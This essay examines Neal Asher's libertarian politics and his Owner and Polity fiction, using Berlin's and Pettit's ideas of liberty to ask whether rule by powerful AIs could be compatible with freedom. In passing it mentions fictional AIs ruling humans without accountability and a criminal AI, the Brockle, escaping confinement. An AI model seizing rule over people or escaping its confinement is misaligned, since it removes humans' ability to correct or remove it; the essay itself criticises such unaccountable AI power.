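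### What he means by dystopia

Mirenayat also asked about dystopia, and Asher pointed to the Owner trilogy. Its Earth is overpopulated and running out of resources, but he said the main dystopian element, as in Orwell's *1984*, is "the State controlling every detail of how we live", including how people think.

In *Samizdata Review of The Departure* (2013), Asher reposted a review of the first Owner novel from Samizdata, a British libertarian blog, and was pleased that the reviewer, Rob Fisher, was someone "who actually gets it". Fisher describes a government called the Committee, something like the European Union, which has taken over the world because the public was complacent. It no longer pretends to be democratic. It bans cigarettes, uses armed robots against rioting crowds and has dissidents tortured until they conform. It lets clever scientists do research useful to the state, but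 watches them closely or locks them up.

Fisher thought Asher had spotted a slippery slope and followed it to an extreme. In what is evidently his own comment under the post, Asher wrote that many readers had been repelled by his "extrapolation of the things they believe are good". A reviewer in Fantasy Book Review's *Best 100 Fantasy Books of All Time* thought the setting could well be our own world in a few years.

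In *The Owner Trilogy* and the blog posts around it, which he seems to have written in the winter of 2011–12, Asher gave two examples of Britain moving closer to the world of *The Departure*. He attacked a proposal by British doctors to ban smoking in cars, because he expected a total ban to follow, so that people's cars and then their houses would no longer be their own. He also objected to a plan to treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opted out. He asked how long it would be, if the government owned people's bodies, before the law made them keep this "government property" in good condition.

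England later banned smoking in cars carrying children, in 2015, and adopted opt-out organ donation in 2020. But people can still opt out, and no British government has made it a crime to have an unhealthy liver. Asher was right about the next steps in these two cases, but they haven't led to anything like the Committee.

Asher told Barnes & Noble that an authoritarian government with powerful technology was a danger closer to home, and the Committee's armed robots are an example. He also blames the Committee for the absence from *The Departure* of superhuman AI, which could replace the human government. He wrote on his blog that the novel has no technological singularity because "the parasitic state has killed innovation and invention".

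He doesn't think safety is enough to make a society good, either. In Pan Macmillan's *Neal Asher, author of Infinity Engine Q&A*, he recommends T. J. Bass's novel *Half-Past Human*, in which trillions of feeble, programmable people live in underground cities. A Sharps Committee removes anything they might hurt themselves with, which Asher calls "the ultimate extension of today's Health and Safety". He calls the book a dystopia and a lesson in what happens when you make everyone the same. He would presumably also object to a well-meaning AI that protected people in this way.

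In the Owner stories, the alternative to the Committee is a single powerful individual rather than small government. Alan Saul, the hero of the trilogy, can control the computers and robots around him. In the earlier short stories, the Owner is 10,000 years old and rules whole worlds. Asher said in 2013 that this character ruthlessly limits their populations and confines people to certain areas. In one story, "Owner Space", fugitives from an oppressive human society called the Collective can only save themselves by entering his territory. In these stories, as in the Polity, people escape a bad human government by coming under a ruler with almost unlimited power. This may not reflect Asher's political ideals, since a single immensely powerful character makes for a good story, but it shows that he can imagine such a ruler as a refuge.

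### His complaints about real governments

In 2015 an interviewer from SFX suggested that Asher was "politically conservative", while admitting that this was shorthand. Asher replied that the division between left and right in Britain was a joke. To him, both main parties looked like "Orwell's pigs", the animals in *Animal Farm* who lead a revolution against the farmer and end up living like him. He said both consisted of career politicians whose salaries, pensions and privileges had cut them off from reality. He thought the true division was between authoritarians and libertarians, and called himself a libertarian in the sense of a "classic liberal". He quoted a definition that calls for "as much liberty as possible" and "as little government as necessary".

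Many of his complaints are about waste and self-interest. In the Greek interview from about 2012, he told GamesRadar+ that bad government was leaving Greeks he knew "frustrated, powerless". Three years later he told SFX that the Greek government was struggling to pay for its "bloated bureaucracy" and was taxing people who owned property but had hardly any money. He said it seemed to invent a new tax every few months and often abandoned it after failing to collect it.

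Asher also complained about interference. In January 2009 Asher (2009) came across police turning drivers back from about six inches of floodwater, and he asked whether the British were such wimps that they needed protection from puddles. That month he also argued that inventors do more for people than politicians do, writing that the inventor of the washing machine had relieved more drudgery than "any number of politicians". This fits his comparison of AI with a pair of pliers, since in both cases he expects more from a good tool than from a politician.

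He doesn't want to abolish government altogether. In a post from the winter of 2011–12, he argued for breaking up and privatising the National Health Service, but he would still have made everyone buy medical insurance.

An honest and competent AI government might end much of the waste and self-interest but still interfere in people's lives. Asher's Polity suggests why it might not, although he doesn't spell this out. A government has less reason to tax people when nobody lacks resources, and less reason to stop them smoking when medicine can cure everything. But much of this restraint would come from abundance, and human politicians might also interfere less if they had it.

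Asher's blog has one comment on how the Polity fits his politics, and it is sarcastic. After a critic called him right-wing and perhaps a fascist, Asher replied that he was "always protesting about big autocratic government" and that surely everyone could see the Polity was "the fascist state I wished we all lived in". He was plainly denying that he wanted a fascist state, but he didn't explain in the comment why a government of all-powerful AIs isn't itself big and autocratic.

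### How much government, and by whom?

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made a distinction that removes much of the conflict. Asher doesn't mention Berlin or the later philosopher Philip Pettit in these interviews and posts, so applying their ideas to him is analysis, not an account of his reasoning.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 Oxford lecture, Berlin separated two questions that people often confuse: how far others interfere with what a person does, and who governs. A democratic majority may forbid many things that a liberal-minded despot would allow. Berlin called freedom from interference "negative" liberty, and he thought it was compatible with some kinds of autocracy.

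Asher's definition of a classical liberal concerns how much government there should be, while his forecast about AI concerns who will govern. So, in Berlin's terms, he can want both very little government and AI rulers without contradiction. Publishers Weekly's review of the novel *Brass Man* describes this combination in the Polity, where people have considerable freedom but AIs make all the important decisions.

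Berlin's argument only partly supports Asher, though. Berlin showed that a despot could respect liberty, but he also thought that self-government was, on the whole, a better safeguard for it. He also warned about rulers who force people to do things by claiming that they would really want them if they were wiser. People would be especially tempted to trust such claims from an AI that thinks better than they do. According to SelfAwarePatterns, the Polity's AIs are supposed to act in humanity's best interests, but in ways that people don't always agree with.

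Asher also seems to care who governs. In November 2011 the prime ministers of Greece and Italy resigned during the euro crisis, and two economists who had not stood for election replaced them. Asher complained that "technocrats" had ousted elected leaders, and he listed this with the smoking ban among the changes that gave the state more power. In 2008 he had also complained that Gordon Brown, who had become prime minister without a general election, was unelected. These objections would also apply to an AI that took over because it managed better, since it would be an unelected technocrat too.

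In an earlier post about the same two appointments, Asher refused to call the new leaders technocrats because the word suggests a pragmatism that he thought the European elite lacked. Perhaps he would accept a genuine expert, or he may want elections only because human rulers can't be trusted without them. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, argued in 1788 that if angels governed people, government would need no controls. Asher's case for AI rule makes sense if the machines are close enough to angels, but in his fiction some of them, such as Penny Royal, are not.

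### The kindly master

Pettit's objection applies even to a machine that behaves perfectly. He belongs to the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in her choices at will, even without using it. Pettit doesn't oppose government as such. According to a contributor to Loughborough University's blog, he asks which institutions best realise freedom, whereas anarchists reject the modern state.

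In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never gives him an order. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave is free, but most people would say he is still a slave. He can do as he likes only because his master lets him, and he has to keep the master happy.

A woman on a peaceful Polity world might smoke in her car, drive through floods, pay no tax and say whatever she likes about Earth Central. The AI that runs her planet might never have interfered with her, but she would have no means of removing it. She would be freer, in Berlin's negative sense, than Asher was when the police turned him back from a puddle. For Pettit, the AI would still dominate her, because it could take away her car at any time and she could do nothing about it.

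A believer in AI rule might reply that the AI is so unlikely to do this that its power hardly matters. Pettit answered a similar point in a 2011 article on Berlin. Berlin had argued that a prisoner can't make himself free just by losing his wish to leave, and Pettit added that the prisoner can't do it by charming the guard either. If freedom depended only on how likely interference was, the woman could make herself freer by flattering the AI and keeping her opinions to herself. But flattery and silence seem only to help her cope with a lack of freedom.

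Asher made a similar complaint about the British government in 2008. A change to income tax had left some low earners worse off, and the government told them they could get the money back through tax credits. He said this made citizens "clients of the state", who might get a little of their own money back "if you ask us nicely and do precisely what we say". He objected partly to the tax, but also to having to please the people in power. The woman on the Polity world depends on her rulers for far more, including the technology that could keep her alive forever.

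He could fairly answer that the British voter isn't in a much better position. One vote among tens of millions rarely changes anything, and if both main parties are Orwell's pigs, removing one only brings in the other. Republicans like Pettit accept that no single citizen controls the government. They rely on voters as a whole, courts, a free press and the right to challenge decisions to stop rulers from acting as they please. These protections often work badly, but the woman may have none.

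The novels contain some checks on the AIs. In *Dark Diamond*, Ian Cormac has acquired superhuman powers and acts as a kind of watchdog over the Polity's AIs. AIs also restrain each other, since the Brockle, a criminal AI in *Infinity Engine*, was confined until it escaped before the story begins. Either check might stop an AI from taking the woman's car. But she can't dismiss Cormac or the AI, so she would depend on his goodwill as well. She could step through a runcible to another world, but Earth Central would rule there too if that world belonged to the Polity.

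For Pettit, the woman would need a share in controlling the AI, such as a vote to remove it or a court that could overrule it. Making the AI kinder wouldn't solve the problem. Neither the vote nor the court would require the AI to interfere with her any more than it does now, so a classical liberal could accept both. But people would then have the final say again, and Asher has little faith in their ability to govern themselves.
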